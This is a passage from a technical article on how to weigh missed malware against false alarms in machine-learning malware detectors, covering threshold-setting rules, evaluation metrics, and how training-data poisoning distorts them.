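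Rhode Island Hospital, the largest in the state, sent emergency patients without traumas to other hospitals and postponed some elective surgery, according to AP's *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk, reboots PCs* (2010). A spokeswoman said patient care continued with backup procedures. Kentucky state police had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars, according to InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup*.

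The number of affected machines is uncertain. McAfee said the update had affected less than 0.5% of its business customers. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions guesses as high as 300,000 machines, which is 0.5% of the 60 million business users McAfee claimed. The head of a security company said that 50,000 PCs had failed at one multinational and that a technician had to repair each one by hand. If each repair took half an hour at the Oak Ridge rate of $70 an hour, that company alone would have spent $1.75 million on labour. McAfee offered to reimburse affected users, according to eWeek's *McAfee Offers to Reimburse Users Affected by Buggy Security Update*, so the vendor bore some of the cost.

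The error came from a signature update, not a learned model, but a learned detector that deletes or quarantines files without human approval could do the same kind of damage. The Oak Ridge models don't include such damage, because in them a false alarm never takes more than an hour's work.

The incident also shows that the total cost of an error depends on how many computers have the file. A new piece of malware may reach only a few machines, while a Windows component can be on every Windows machine. At $1,000 per miss and $35 per false alarm, flagging a harmless file costs more in total than missing the malware once the harmless file is on about 29 times as many machines. That multiple is lower if the false alarm also stops each machine from working.

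### When analysts cannot read every alert

The Oak Ridge models assign the same cost to every alert, however many there are. But analysts have limited time, and Bridges and colleagues acknowledge that many alerts would go unread during a surge. A false alarm can then cause a miss by taking time an analyst needed to investigate a real detection.

There are few measurements of the burden of false alarms. Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, quote a Ponemon Institute survey in which organisations considered 19% of their alerts reliable and investigated only 4%. The survey put the average cost of time wasted on inaccurate information at $1.27 million a year. These figures are old, come from organisations' own estimates and cover security alerts in general, so they are weak evidence about malware detectors today.

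In the AndroVenom results, 10% poisoning raised the neural network's false alarms about fivefold with detection held at 95%. Suppose the network scans 10,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, and analysts have time to check 100 alerts chosen at random.

| | Malicious apps flagged | False alarms | Malicious apps that analysts reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 95 | 208 | About 31 |
| After poisoning | 95 | 1,099 | About 8 |

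The detection rate has not changed, but the analysts find about a quarter as much malware. The loss would probably be smaller if they checked the highest-scoring alerts first. Automatically blocking every flagged app would eliminate the loss, but more than a thousand harmless apps would stop working.

### How antivirus tests treat the two errors

Antivirus vendors have strong reasons to avoid false alarms. Katz and Livshits call them "supremely costly" to vendors and note that they attract much more bad press than misses do. Independent testers also lower a product's rating for false alarms.

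AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) evaluated 20 consumer products in March with 10,000 malware samples and a set of clean files. A product could raise up to ten false alarms without penalty. The awards, from best to worst, are Advanced+, Advanced, Standard and Tested.

| Product | Malware missed | False alarms | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 3 | 2 | Advanced+ |
| Total Defense, VIPRE | 9 | 4 | Advanced+ |
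| F-Secure, TotalAV | 2 | 19 | Advanced |
| Malwarebytes | 41 | 23 | Tested |
| Panda | 83 | 54 | Tested |
| Trend Micro | 91 | 8 | Tested |

F-Secure and TotalAV missed the least malware but received a lower award than Total Defense and VIPRE, which missed more. In total, eight products lost at least one award level because of false alarms. Trend Micro stayed within the false-alarm limit but still got the lowest award because it missed 91 samples.

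The rules for business products are even stricter about false alarms. To earn approval in July 2026, a product had to stop at least 90% of the malware and raise no false alarms on common business software. It could therefore pass after missing 100 of the 1,000 malware samples, but a single false alarm on that software would make it fail. All 16 products avoided such false alarms, and 15 earned approval.

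These rules do not directly measure harm, since AV-Comparatives penalises false alarms partly because a vendor could otherwise score well by flagging files too freely. Most false alarms affect rarely used files, and vendors usually correct false alarms on popular ones quickly. But a detection rule that wrongly flags a rare program may later flag a common one.

The products in the March test stopped 99.79% of the malware on average, far more than those in the Oak Ridge studies. Part of the gap is probably because the Oak Ridge tests had no internet connection, which many products use to look up suspicious files. The Oak Ridge researchers also used more unusual file types and argued that commercial tests were too easy. AV-Comparatives now removes some of the samples that every product detects.

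If a product really stopped 99.79% of malware, false alarms would become more important. Out of 580 malicious files a year, it would miss about 1.2, which would cost roughly $1,200 under the assumptions of *AI ATAC 1*. A false positive rate of 0.07%, or 35 false alarms, would cost as much.

But a product with a high average score can still miss attacks that do great harm. In a July 2026 test of home products, SE Labs (2026) found few problems with false alarms, but only two products stopped every targeted attack. The others let through between one and ten. SE Labs points out that a single targeted attack is enough to breach an organisation.

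### Other layers of defence

A miss does less harm if another part of the product catches the malware later. In the March test, scanning alone detected 96.8% of the samples on average when the computer was online. Other protections stopped about 93% of the remaining samples once they ran, so 0.21% of all samples infected the machine.

This changes the cost ratio for the scanner. If malware that gets past every layer costs $1,000, and the later layers stop the rest for free, an average miss by the scanner costs about $66, less than twice the $35 cost of a false alarm. If an analyst has to investigate each piece of malware that the later layers stop, triage and response add $175 each time under the assumptions of *AI ATAC 1*. The average miss then costs about $230, or 6.5 times as much as a false alarm.

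Malware that a poisoned static model misses may therefore still set off an alarm when it runs. But the 93% is an average over ordinary malware, and an attacker who tests a program against the whole product can evade detection more often. The later layers help only if they examine files that the first one has cleared. In the two-threshold design that Ponte and colleagues describe, a backdoor that pushes the score below the lower threshold would let the malware skip the dynamic model too.

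## Where should the detection threshold be set?

The threshold with the lowest expected cost depends on how much a miss costs relative to a false alarm and on how common malware is. If a miss costs 28 times as much as a false alarm, as in the Oak Ridge models, flagging a file lowers the expected cost once its chance of being malware exceeds about 3.4%. Many vendors instead fix a very low false positive rate and accept the detection rate that comes with it. Poisoning raises the expected cost of either approach and can corrupt the data that vendors use to set the threshold.

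### The rule from expected cost

Let p be the probability that a file is malware, C_FN the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. Passing the file costs p × C_FN on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is cheaper if

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this cut-off in a more general form. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 0.5 when the costs are equal, 0.1 when a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and 0.9 in the reverse case.

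Correct decisions can cost money too, and the general form includes those costs. In *Beyond the Hype*, a miss costs $2,000, but handling a real detection costs about $350 in analysts' time, so catching malware at once saves only $1,650. Replacing C_FN with $1,650 raises the cut-off from 3.4% to 4.1%.

Costs can also differ from file to file. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the transaction. Similarly, a false alarm costs more when it blocks a program that many computers need. If blocking a Windows component would do $100,000 of damage and a miss would do $1,000, the detector should flag that component only when it is 99% sure the file is malware. Many products first check a list of known harmless files, which has much the same effect.

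In this rule, p is the probability that a file is malware, given the mix of files the detector scans in deployment. Most training sets are about half malware, so a model trained on them gives probabilities that are far too high for a network where malware is rare. Elkan shows how to correct them, provided that only the proportions of the two classes have changed. For a model trained on equal classes, the correction multiplies the model's odds by the odds of malware in deployment. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in training. If 1% of files in deployment are malware, the odds become 9 to 99, or a probability of 8.3%. Under the rule, a vendor with a cost ratio of 28 would still flag the file, but one with a ratio of 9 would not.

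The rule also requires scores that are accurate probabilities, and many classifiers' scores are not. Drebin's sum of weights, for example, is not a probability. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a common type of classifier, usually gives probabilities that are too extreme but tends to rank files correctly, and recommends finding its threshold by experiment.

### The same rule on the ROC curve

An experiment of this kind needs only the ROC curve. If π is the base rate, the average cost per file is

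π × (1 − TPR) × C_FN + (1 − π) × FPR × C_FP

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show that two points on the graph cost the same if the line between them has the slope

(1 − π) × C_FP / (π × C_FN)

On a smooth, concave ROC curve, the cheapest threshold is at the point where the curve has this slope. Loosening the threshold where the curve is steeper saves more through extra detections than it costs in false alarms, while a stricter threshold saves money where the curve is flatter.

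Provost and Fawcett give an example with five negative cases per positive case. If both errors cost the same, the slope is 5. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, and the best threshold is much looser. With the Oak Ridge figures of 1.16% malware and a cost ratio of 28.5, the slope is about 3, which is why one extra percentage point of false alarms cost as much as three lost percentage points of detection.

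### An example with one million files

Suppose the boosted trees from the AndroVenom experiments scan a million files, of which 10,000 are malicious. The table applies the rates that Lan and colleagues measured to these files.

| Training data | False positive rate | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1% | 9,900 | 350 |
| Clean | 0.1% | 990 | 1,480 |
| 20% poisoned | 1% | 9,900 | 870 |
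| 20% poisoned | 0.1% | 990 | 2,820 |

With clean data, moving from the looser threshold to the stricter one avoids 8,910 false alarms and adds 1,130 misses. This is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than 7.9 false alarms. After poisoning, the same move adds 1,950 misses, and is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than 4.6 false alarms.

A vendor with a cost ratio of 6 should therefore switch from the stricter threshold to the looser one after the attack. With clean data, its total cost, counted in false alarms, is 9,870 at the stricter threshold and 12,000 at the looser one. With poisoned data, the total is 17,910 at the stricter threshold and 15,120 at the looser one.

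These break-evens are rough because the detection rate at 0.1% varied a lot between the ten random splits. Shifting that rate by one standard deviation in either direction puts the first break-even between 5.7 and 12.7, and the second between 3.2 and 7.9.

Lan and colleagues also report a third threshold, at which the clean trees reached 95% detection with a false positive rate of 0.6%. This would mean 5,940 false alarms and 500 misses. Of the three thresholds, it has the lowest total cost when a miss costs between about 5 and 26 times as much as a false alarm. The strictest threshold is best below that range, and the loosest is best above it.

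If only 0.1% of the files are malicious, tightening the false-alarm limit from 1% to 0.1% avoids 8,991 false alarms and adds 113 misses, so it lowers the total cost unless a miss costs more than about 80 false alarms. With poisoned data, it adds 195 misses and the break-even ratio falls to 46. At the Oak Ridge cost ratio of 28.5, the 0.1% limit is therefore cheaper here, but the 1% limit is cheaper on the network where 1% of the files are malicious.

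A threshold tuned on a test set full of malware can therefore be wrong in deployment. Massidda, Soi and Giacinto (2026), in *Don't Trust Us*, trained Drebin's linear model on Android apps from 2024 and early 2025 and tested it on apps from the end of 2025. The model detected 65.7% of the malware with its original threshold, and 84.2% after they retuned it and chose the threshold with the best F1 score.

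In the test set, 43% of the apps were malicious. At that proportion, the reported precision implies that the false positive rate rose from 3.7% to 11.7%. Where 1% of apps are malicious, the new threshold would be worthwhile only if a miss cost more than about 43 times as much as a false alarm.

### Capping the false positive rate

The alternative to assigning costs to both errors is the Neyman-Pearson approach, which sets a maximum false positive rate, α, and detects as much malware as possible within it. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, gives two reasons to prefer this approach: the cost rule requires known costs and does not guarantee any particular false positive rate.

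Capping the false positive rate and minimizing expected cost both rank files by their probability of being malware and set a threshold in that ranking, so every cap implies a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. For boosted trees trained on clean data, when 1% of files are malware, a cap of 0.1% costs less than a false positive rate of 0.6% only if a miss costs less than about five false alarms. The Oak Ridge estimate is much higher, at 28.

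Vendors may still have good reasons for such a strict cap. Malware may be rarer among their customers' files than the Oak Ridge studies assume. If only 0.1% of files are malware, the cap comes out ahead in the same comparison for any cost ratio up to about 51. A vendor's false alarms may also do more harm than wasting half an hour of an analyst's time, as when McAfee's update disabled Windows machines.

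The cost rule suits an organisation that knows roughly what an alert costs and how much malware it receives, and whose analysts check each alert before anything is deleted. A cap on the false positive rate suits a vendor that ships one product to many customers with different base rates, because the false positive rate does not depend on the base rate. It also suits cases where the harm from false alarms rises sharply beyond some point, such as the number of alerts analysts can read in a day.

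The drawback of a cap on false alarms is that it doesn't account for missed malware. In the example above, poisoning nearly doubled the trees' misses at the 0.1% limit, but a vendor that tracked only false alarms would not have noticed the increase.

### How poisoning can defeat a low cut-off

A low cut-off on a learned probability is vulnerable to a different kind of damage. Suppose a vendor has a cost ratio of 9, trains on the same mix of files that it expects in use, and flags every file that scores above 0.1. An attacker then gets 10% of the benign training files labelled malicious. By the label-noise formula, the model learns

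q = 0.9p + 0.1

so every score is at least 0.1. Any file with the slightest chance of being malware now exceeds the cut-off, and the detector flags nearly everything.

In general, the attack succeeds once the share of mislabelled benign files reaches the cut-off. A vendor more worried about missed malware sets a lower cut-off, so the attacker needs less poison. At the Oak Ridge cost ratio, a share of 3.4% would be enough.

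A very high cut-off can make a poisoned detector miss malware. If 10% of the malware in the training set is labelled benign, no score can exceed 0.9, so a detector that flags only files scoring above 0.9 will flag nothing.

To mislabel 10% of all benign files in a commercial training set of 20 million, an attacker would have to poison nearly two million files. An attacker who wants false alarms on only one kind of program can poison far fewer files, because only 10% of the training files of that kind need to be mislabeled.

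Training on equal numbers of malicious and benign files gives some protection. If 1% of files in use are malware and the cost ratio is 9, the converted cut-off on such a model's score is about 0.917. The same mislabelling makes this act like a cut-off of 0.907 on the true probability in the balanced data, which hardly matters. Setting the cut-off by counting false alarms on trusted benign files also still works, but neither method corrects the model's ranking of files if poisoning has made it worse.

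### Why the threshold needs separate, trusted data

A model usually fits the files it learned from better than new ones, so its false positive rate is usually lower on the training set than on new files. Vendors therefore need a separate set of files to choose the threshold. But if those files come from the same public sources as the training set, an attacker may be able to poison both sets.

Malware labelled benign does the most damage here, because the vendor counts each correct detection of it as a false alarm and raises the threshold. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, analyse this problem for any two classes with a cap on one of the errors. In their example, the scores of the two classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and 2. If the lower class is benign files, the higher one is malware, and false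 alarms are capped at 5%, then with correct labels a threshold of about 1.64 meets the cap and detects 64% of the malware. If 15% of the files labelled benign are really malware, the measured false positive rate falls to 5% only at a threshold of 2.52, where the detector catches just 30%. The true false positive rate is then about 0.6%, so the cap holds, but the detector loses more than half its detections.

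Malware mislabelled as benign does more harm when the cap on the false positive rate is strict. Suppose a share c of the files labelled benign is malware, and the classifier detects it at the same rate as other malware (the true positive rate, TPR). Each of these detections counts as a false positive, so the measured false positive rate is at least c × TPR. A vendor that keeps the measured rate below α can therefore detect at most α/c of all malware. With a cap of 0.1% and 1% contamination, the vendor can detect at most 10% of malware.

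Yao and colleagues offer a correction that lowers the threshold again, but it requires an estimate of the contamination that is certain not to exceed the true level. In one of their simulations, estimates that were right on average did not reliably keep false alarms under the cap.

Trusted benign files are easier to get than trusted malware, since a vendor can take them from official software installations. This is a practical advantage of the capped approach, which needs only benign files to set the threshold. But official software may not resemble what customers run.

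### Why very low rates are hard to guarantee

Even with perfect labels, a detector that meets a cap on false positives in testing can exceed it in use. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and chose the loosest threshold that kept the measured false positive rate at or below 5%. The true rate was above 5% in about half of the datasets. Splitting the data and averaging over the parts did not help.

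Their solution is to aim below the cap. The vendor scores n benign files that it kept out of training, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th score as the threshold. This leaves n − k false alarms among those files. Tong and colleagues choose the smallest k for which

Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j) ≤ δ, summed over j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j files out of n. The sum is the probability that n files would produce so few false alarms if the true rate were exactly α. Keeping the sum below δ limits the chance of exceeding the cap to δ, for example 5%. For a cap of 0.1%, the method gives these results.

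| Benign files kept out of training | False alarms expected at a 0.1% rate | False alarms the method allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 3 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 83 |

To guarantee with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 0.1%, a vendor needs at least 2,995 benign files. For a cap of 0.001%, it needs about 300,000. These minimums come from the condition (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, which *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) sets out, where α is the cap, n is the number of files and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding the cap. A vendor with only the minimum has to set the threshold at its highest benign score, which is much higher than necessary, so it misses more malware. With more files, it can use a lower threshold and keep the same guarantee.

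Measuring a low false-alarm rate accurately takes many benign files. The standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so a count of 100 false alarms has a standard error of about 10%. Getting that many false alarms takes about 100,000 benign files at a rate of 0.1% and ten million at 0.001%. The AndroVenom test sets allowed only four false alarms at the 0.1% limit, so the standard error was about half the rate. A test set with near-duplicate files needs to be larger still, because many copies of one program provide little more information than one copy.

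In *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) reported that in every earlier study they knew of, researchers had either chosen the threshold on the test set or not explained how they chose it. A vendor cannot choose a threshold from test results because it has to fix the threshold before new files arrive. In the paper's tests, choosing the threshold on the test set could change the reported detection rate by more than 30% in relative terms, with larger errors at lower false positive rates.

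Nguyen and colleagues chose the threshold on data separate from the test set, so their results show the gap between the intended and actual false positive rates. On SOREL-20M, they aimed for a rate below 0.1%. Boosted trees reached 0.149% on the test set, while neural networks stayed just below the limit at 0.097%. The threshold had been chosen using 2.5 million files, far too many for chance to explain the boosted trees' excess. The test files must therefore have differed from those used to choose the threshold, so the guarantee of Tong and colleagues, which assumes that new files resemble the old, would not have held either.

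At a false positive rate of 0.001%, the study raised the detection rate from an expected 69% to 80%. The gain came mostly from averaging five neural networks that differed only in their random starting values. Adjusting the threshold for each file according to how much the networks disagreed added only about 0.2 percentage points.

Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a result is unlikely to be accurate if the size of the test set times the false positive rate is below 100. Their own result at a false positive rate of 0.001% does not meet this standard, because with 2.8 million benign files in the test set, they could expect only 28 false alarms.

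### Two thresholds with analysts in between

A detector with two thresholds can send the files that score between them to an analyst. If a review costs C_R and analysts never make mistakes, review is the cheapest option for a file when

C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP

For example, suppose a miss costs $1,000, wrongly blocking a program costs $200 and a review costs $35. The detector should then send files with a 3.5% to 82.5% probability of being malware for review and block those above that range. With a single threshold and no review, it would block everything above 16.7%. In the Oak Ridge models, an analyst reads every alert, so a false alarm costs the same as a review and an upper threshold is unnecessary.

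Review helps only if the detector's mistakes are among the files it is unsure about. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested this with ten Android detectors from July 2022 to December 2024. About a tenth of the apps were malicious. Each month the detectors learned from 400 newly labelled apps. The tests covered 16 combinations, because some detectors had more than one way of measuring uncertainty and Transcendent, one of the drift detectors described earlier, had four versions.

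The 400 most uncertain apps made up 11.7% of a month's intake on average and contained between 17.2% and 30.6% of the errors, whereas a random 400 would have contained 11.7%. Analysts who reviewed those 400 apps each month would have missed at least two thirds of the errors, even with the best combination. One detector, DRMD, was wrong in 13.0% of its most confident 1% of verdicts, compared with 8.1% under a random ranking.

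Herzog and colleagues also measured how accurate the detectors were on the apps not referred for review. For 9 of the 16 combinations, the F1 score was lower on these apps than on all apps, because many uncertain apps were malware that the detector had correctly flagged. Withholding them removed detections faster than it removed errors. One detector's F1 score fell by 13.3 points with one measure of uncertainty and rose by 4.1 with another, although its verdicts were identical. All four versions of Transcendent gained between 6 and 7 points. Analysts would still catch malware among the apps they reviewed, so a lower score on the remaining apps does not prove that the whole system got worse.

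The workload was also hard to control, even without an attack. Every month, the researchers set the threshold so that it would have referred 400 apps a month to analysts over the previous half year. The average share of apps it actually referred ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%, depending on the combination. At the highest share, analysts would have received about twice as many apps as planned.

### Detectors with several stages

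A slower automatic test costs less than an analyst, but it must work on difficult files. Massidda and colleagues gave their Android detector two thresholds and sent the apps that scored between them to a sandbox, an isolated environment where apps can be run and observed. The first stage deferred 6.7% of the test apps. Its F1 score was 0.87 on the apps it decided, compared with 0.84 on all apps with a single threshold. Setting aside the hard apps was likely to improve the score somewhat.

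The researchers then ran 50 malicious and 50 harmless deferred apps in a commercial sandbox, first with no one using them and then with a person operating them.

| Apps | How the sandbox ran them | Rated malicious or suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Automatically | 22% |
| Harmless | Automatically | About 70% |
| Malicious | With a person | 80% |
| Harmless | With a person | 78% |

When the sandbox ran automatically, it rated harmless apps as suspicious far more often than it did malware. When a person operated the app, it gave both kinds nearly the same ratings. Massidda and colleagues conclude that the sandbox's automated verdicts on harmless deferred apps are unreliable. The sample is small and covers one sandbox, but a second stage with these error rates would add almost nothing to the first.

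Ponte and colleagues built a Windows malware detector that uses signatures, a static boosted-tree model and a dynamic model. In the standard version, the static model has one threshold and sends every file it does not flag to the dynamic model. This version takes at least four seconds per file on average, because nearly all harmless files go through every stage. Most versions with two thresholds were about ten times faster.

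The widest setting cleared files scoring up to 0.037 and blocked those scoring at least 0.963. A version with this setting detected about 96% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. Detection improved as fewer files reached the dynamic model, because that model was less accurate than the static one.

But the fast version was easier to evade. When Ponte and colleagues altered malware to look harmless, the standard version was the most robust in almost all tests. If the system automatically cleared files across a wide range of scores, an attacker could defeat it by fooling the static model alone. Clearing only files that scored below about 0.003 was a better compromise.

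The cost rule explains why the wide range looks safe. The training set was 71% malware, so if the scores are accurate probabilities and 1% of files in use are malicious, a file that scores 0.037 has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of being malware. At $1,000 per miss, clearing such a file costs 16 cents on average. This calculation holds only if malware rarely scores that low, and an attacker can invalidate it by altering malware to lower its score or by planting a backdoor in the classifier.

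Poisoning could also overload the slow dynamic model. If 4% of the benign training files were labeled "malicious", every score would be at least 0.04 under the formula. The static model would then clear no files and would send every harmless one to the dynamic model. This would take only about 1,150 mislabeled files, or 1.1% of the training set. Real trees do not learn probabilities perfectly, so some files would probably still score low enough to pass. Ponte and colleagues leave poisoning to future work, so their experiments do not show how large the effect would be.

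## Which metrics show the damage, and which hide it?

The detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate shows availability poisoning most clearly. Accuracy and the area under the ROC curve may barely change even when the detector misses far more malware. None of these overall scores shows a targeted attack, because it affects too few files. Detecting one requires testing the affected malware family separately, and detecting a backdoor requires testing files that carry the trigger.

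### Why accuracy can hardly fall

Accuracy is the share of all files that the detector classifies correctly. If π is the base rate, then

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

If the false positive rate stays the same, a drop in the detection rate lowers accuracy by π times that drop, where π is the share of test files that are malicious. Accuracy therefore cannot fall by more than π. If 1% of the test files are malicious, a detector that goes from catching all malware to catching none loses one percentage point of accuracy. A program that flags nothing is 99% accurate on this test.

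The same reasoning applies to a single malware family. The overall detection rate is an average of the rates for each family, weighted by the family's share of the malware. If a family makes up 0.05% of malware, missing every sample of it lowers the overall rate by at most 0.05 percentage points. If 1% of files are malware, accuracy falls by at most 0.0005 percentage points, or five files in a million.

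In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) demonstrated this ceiling with a model that identifies vehicles by their sound. After Dahme relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars, the model mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only 2.7% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 points. The 48 recordings were 0.5% of the data but about a quarter of the trucks in the training set, so the low poisoning rate understates how much of that class the attack relabelled.

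### The same attacks under different metrics

The table is based on the earlier example of one million files, 10,000 of them malicious. For availability poisoning, it uses the detection rates that Lan and colleagues measured for boosted trees before and after 20% poisoning, at a false positive rate of 1%. For the targeted attack, it assumes that the clean detector caught all five files of one family and the poisoned detector misses all five. A miss costs 28 times as much as a false alarm.

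| Metric | Clean | Availability poisoning | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.9750% | 98.9230% | 98.9745% |
| F1 score | 0.6531 | 0.6290 | 0.6529 |
| Precision | 49.36% | 47.98% | 49.35% |
| Detection rate | 96.50% | 91.30% | 96.45% |
| Total cost, counted in false alarms | 19,700 | 34,260 | 19,840 |
| Detection rate for the targeted family | 100% | Not measured | 0% |

Availability poisoning raises the number of misses from 350 to 870, but accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Even the clean detector is less accurate than a program that flags nothing. Total cost rises by 74% because it weights each miss heavily. The targeted attack raises total cost by only 0.7%. Weighting every miss equally is a poor assumption here, since the attacker's chosen malware may do far more harm than average. However, a tester can give that malware family its own weight only after identifying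 it.

Accuracy reflects false alarms much more than missed malware, because most files are benign. If the vendor holds the detection rate at 95% instead of the false positive rate at 1%, the same poisoning raises the trees' false positive rate from 0.6% to 3.0%, and accuracy falls from 99.4% to 97.0%. That is a loss of 2.4 points, compared with 0.05 points when the vendor holds the false positive rate fixed.

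The detection rate is also misleading if the false positive rate can change. *CITADEL* (2025) describes an earlier Android detector that missed almost no malware in later years of the LAMDA data, but only because it classified more and more harmless apps as malicious.

Even without an attack, accuracy can hide a serious weakness. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained Drebin's linear model on two datasets, each with 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones. The model detected 96.4% of the malware when it came from Chinese app stores, but 84.6% when it came from Google Play too. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. On the first dataset, the model had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

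### The area under the ROC curve

The AUC gives equal weight to all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, but detectors usually have to operate at 1% or below. If poisoning eliminated all detection in that range and left the rest of the curve unchanged, the AUC would fall by at most 0.01. For the range below 0.1%, the maximum drop is 0.001. In the AndroVenom experiments, 10% poisoning cut the neural network's detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate from 54.9% to 6.2%.

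Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, shows how far AUC can diverge from the detection rate at a low false positive rate. MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes, had an AUC of 0.999993 and caught 99.9% of malware at a 0.1% false positive rate. Canale then trained it without any harmless programs built with one common set of Microsoft programming tools, and tested it on those programs. The AUC was still 0.958, but the network detected no malware at a false positive rate of 1% or below. It gave 18% of the unfamiliar harmless programs a score above 0.999, so any threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also missed the malware.

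A restricted AUC, which Arp and colleagues recommend, avoids much of this problem. It is the area under the curve up to a chosen false positive rate, such as 1%, divided by that rate. The result is the average detection rate over the useful part of the curve. However, a family that makes up 0.05% of malware can lower the restricted AUC by no more than 0.05 percentage points.

### Precision and the base rate

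Many test sets contain equal numbers of malicious and benign files, which makes precision look much better than it will be in use. In terms of the base rate and the two error rates,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The next table applies this formula to the boosted trees with detection held at 95%, where 20% poisoning raises the false positive rate from 0.6% to 3.0%.

| Share of files that are malicious | Precision before poisoning | Precision after poisoning |
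|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 94.6% | 77.9% |
| 1% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| 0.1% | 13.7% | 3.1% |

On a balanced test set, the attack appears to lower precision by 2.5 points. Where 1% of files are malicious, it lowers precision by 37 points, and three out of four alerts are false. But precision is a poor measure of misses. In the earlier example, where the false positive rate stayed at 1%, misses more than doubled while precision fell by only 1.4 points.

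F1 is calculated from precision and recall, so it has the same weakness as precision. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) trained a random forest with MaMaDroid features on a set that was 90% malware. Its F1 score was 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were. The higher score is barely above the 0.95 that flagging every app in that test would give.

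The real base rate of malware is uncertain. Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates for Android from 6% to 18.8% and settled on 10%, but *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) warns that this figure may be out of date. The Oak Ridge studies assumed 1.16% for Windows. A study can report precision at several base rates without further experiments, because precision can be calculated from the base rate and the classifier's two error rates.

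### Test labels from the same source

If the training and test labels come from the same antivirus vote, an attacker may corrupt both. Raff and Nicholas warn that biases in antivirus labels affect the evaluation as well as the model. After a poisoning attack, corrupted test labels can make the poisoned detector look better than a clean one.

Suppose 10,000 test files are labelled "benign", but 100 of them are malware that the attacker got mislabelled. A clean detector flags those 100 files and 1% of the 9,900 harmless ones, so it appears to have 199 false alarms, a false positive rate of 1.99%. The poisoned detector has learned to pass the 100 malicious files and flags only the 99 harmless ones. Its apparent rate is therefore 0.99%, and a vendor that relied on this test would release it instead of the clean detector.

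Arp and colleagues recommend checking labels by hand, for instance by examining the false positives or a random sample. Examining the clean detector's apparent false positives would work well here because half of them are the hidden malware, whereas the poisoned detector's include none of it.

Waiting for antivirus verdicts to settle also helps, but only with false labels that the engines eventually correct. The 6,315 files that Joyce and colleagues set aside are a useful test because every engine missed them at first. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, the boosted trees released with that dataset perform much worse on these files than on the ordinary test set.

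Arp and colleagues, like Raff and Nicholas, advise against removing disputed files from the test set. But Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that one to three engines had flagged, to avoid disadvantaging detectors designed around a different labelling rule. These apps made up about 13% of their source collection.

### Old and new files in the same test

A random split puts files from every period into both the training set and the test set, so the detector can learn from later versions of the malware it has to catch, which is impossible in real use. Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 73% had at least partly used information that would not be available in practice, which they call data snooping.

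Pendlebury and colleagues tested two malware detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. Both detectors scored much lower when all the training apps were older than the test apps than when the apps were split at random.

| Detector | F1, random split | F1, trained on 2014 and tested on 2015–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

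"TESSERACT: Eliminating Experimental Bias in Malware Classification across Space and Time" proposes three rules for a realistic test. Every training file must be older than every test file. The malicious and benign files must come from the same period, or the detector may learn to tell old software from new. The test set must contain a realistic share of malware.

To summarise the results over time, they use the area under time (AUT). For a score f measured in N successive months, it is

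AUT = Σ (f(k) + f(k + 1)) / (2(N − 1)), summed over k from 1 to N − 1

An average like this can hide a short attack. If a detector catches 95% of malware in eleven months of a year but 50% in one month in the middle, its AUT is still 90.9%. The monthly figures would show the drop. The choice of dates can also make a detector look better than it is, so *Beyond the TESSERACT* recommends repeating the test with a window that moves through the data.

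Random splits could make poisoning look weaker or stronger than it would be in use. They leave correctly labelled relatives of the test malware in the training set, which may counteract the poison. But they also let the attacker prepare the poison from files that closely resemble the test malware. The AndroVenom and *Jigsaw Puzzle* experiments both used random splits, so both effects could have affected their results.

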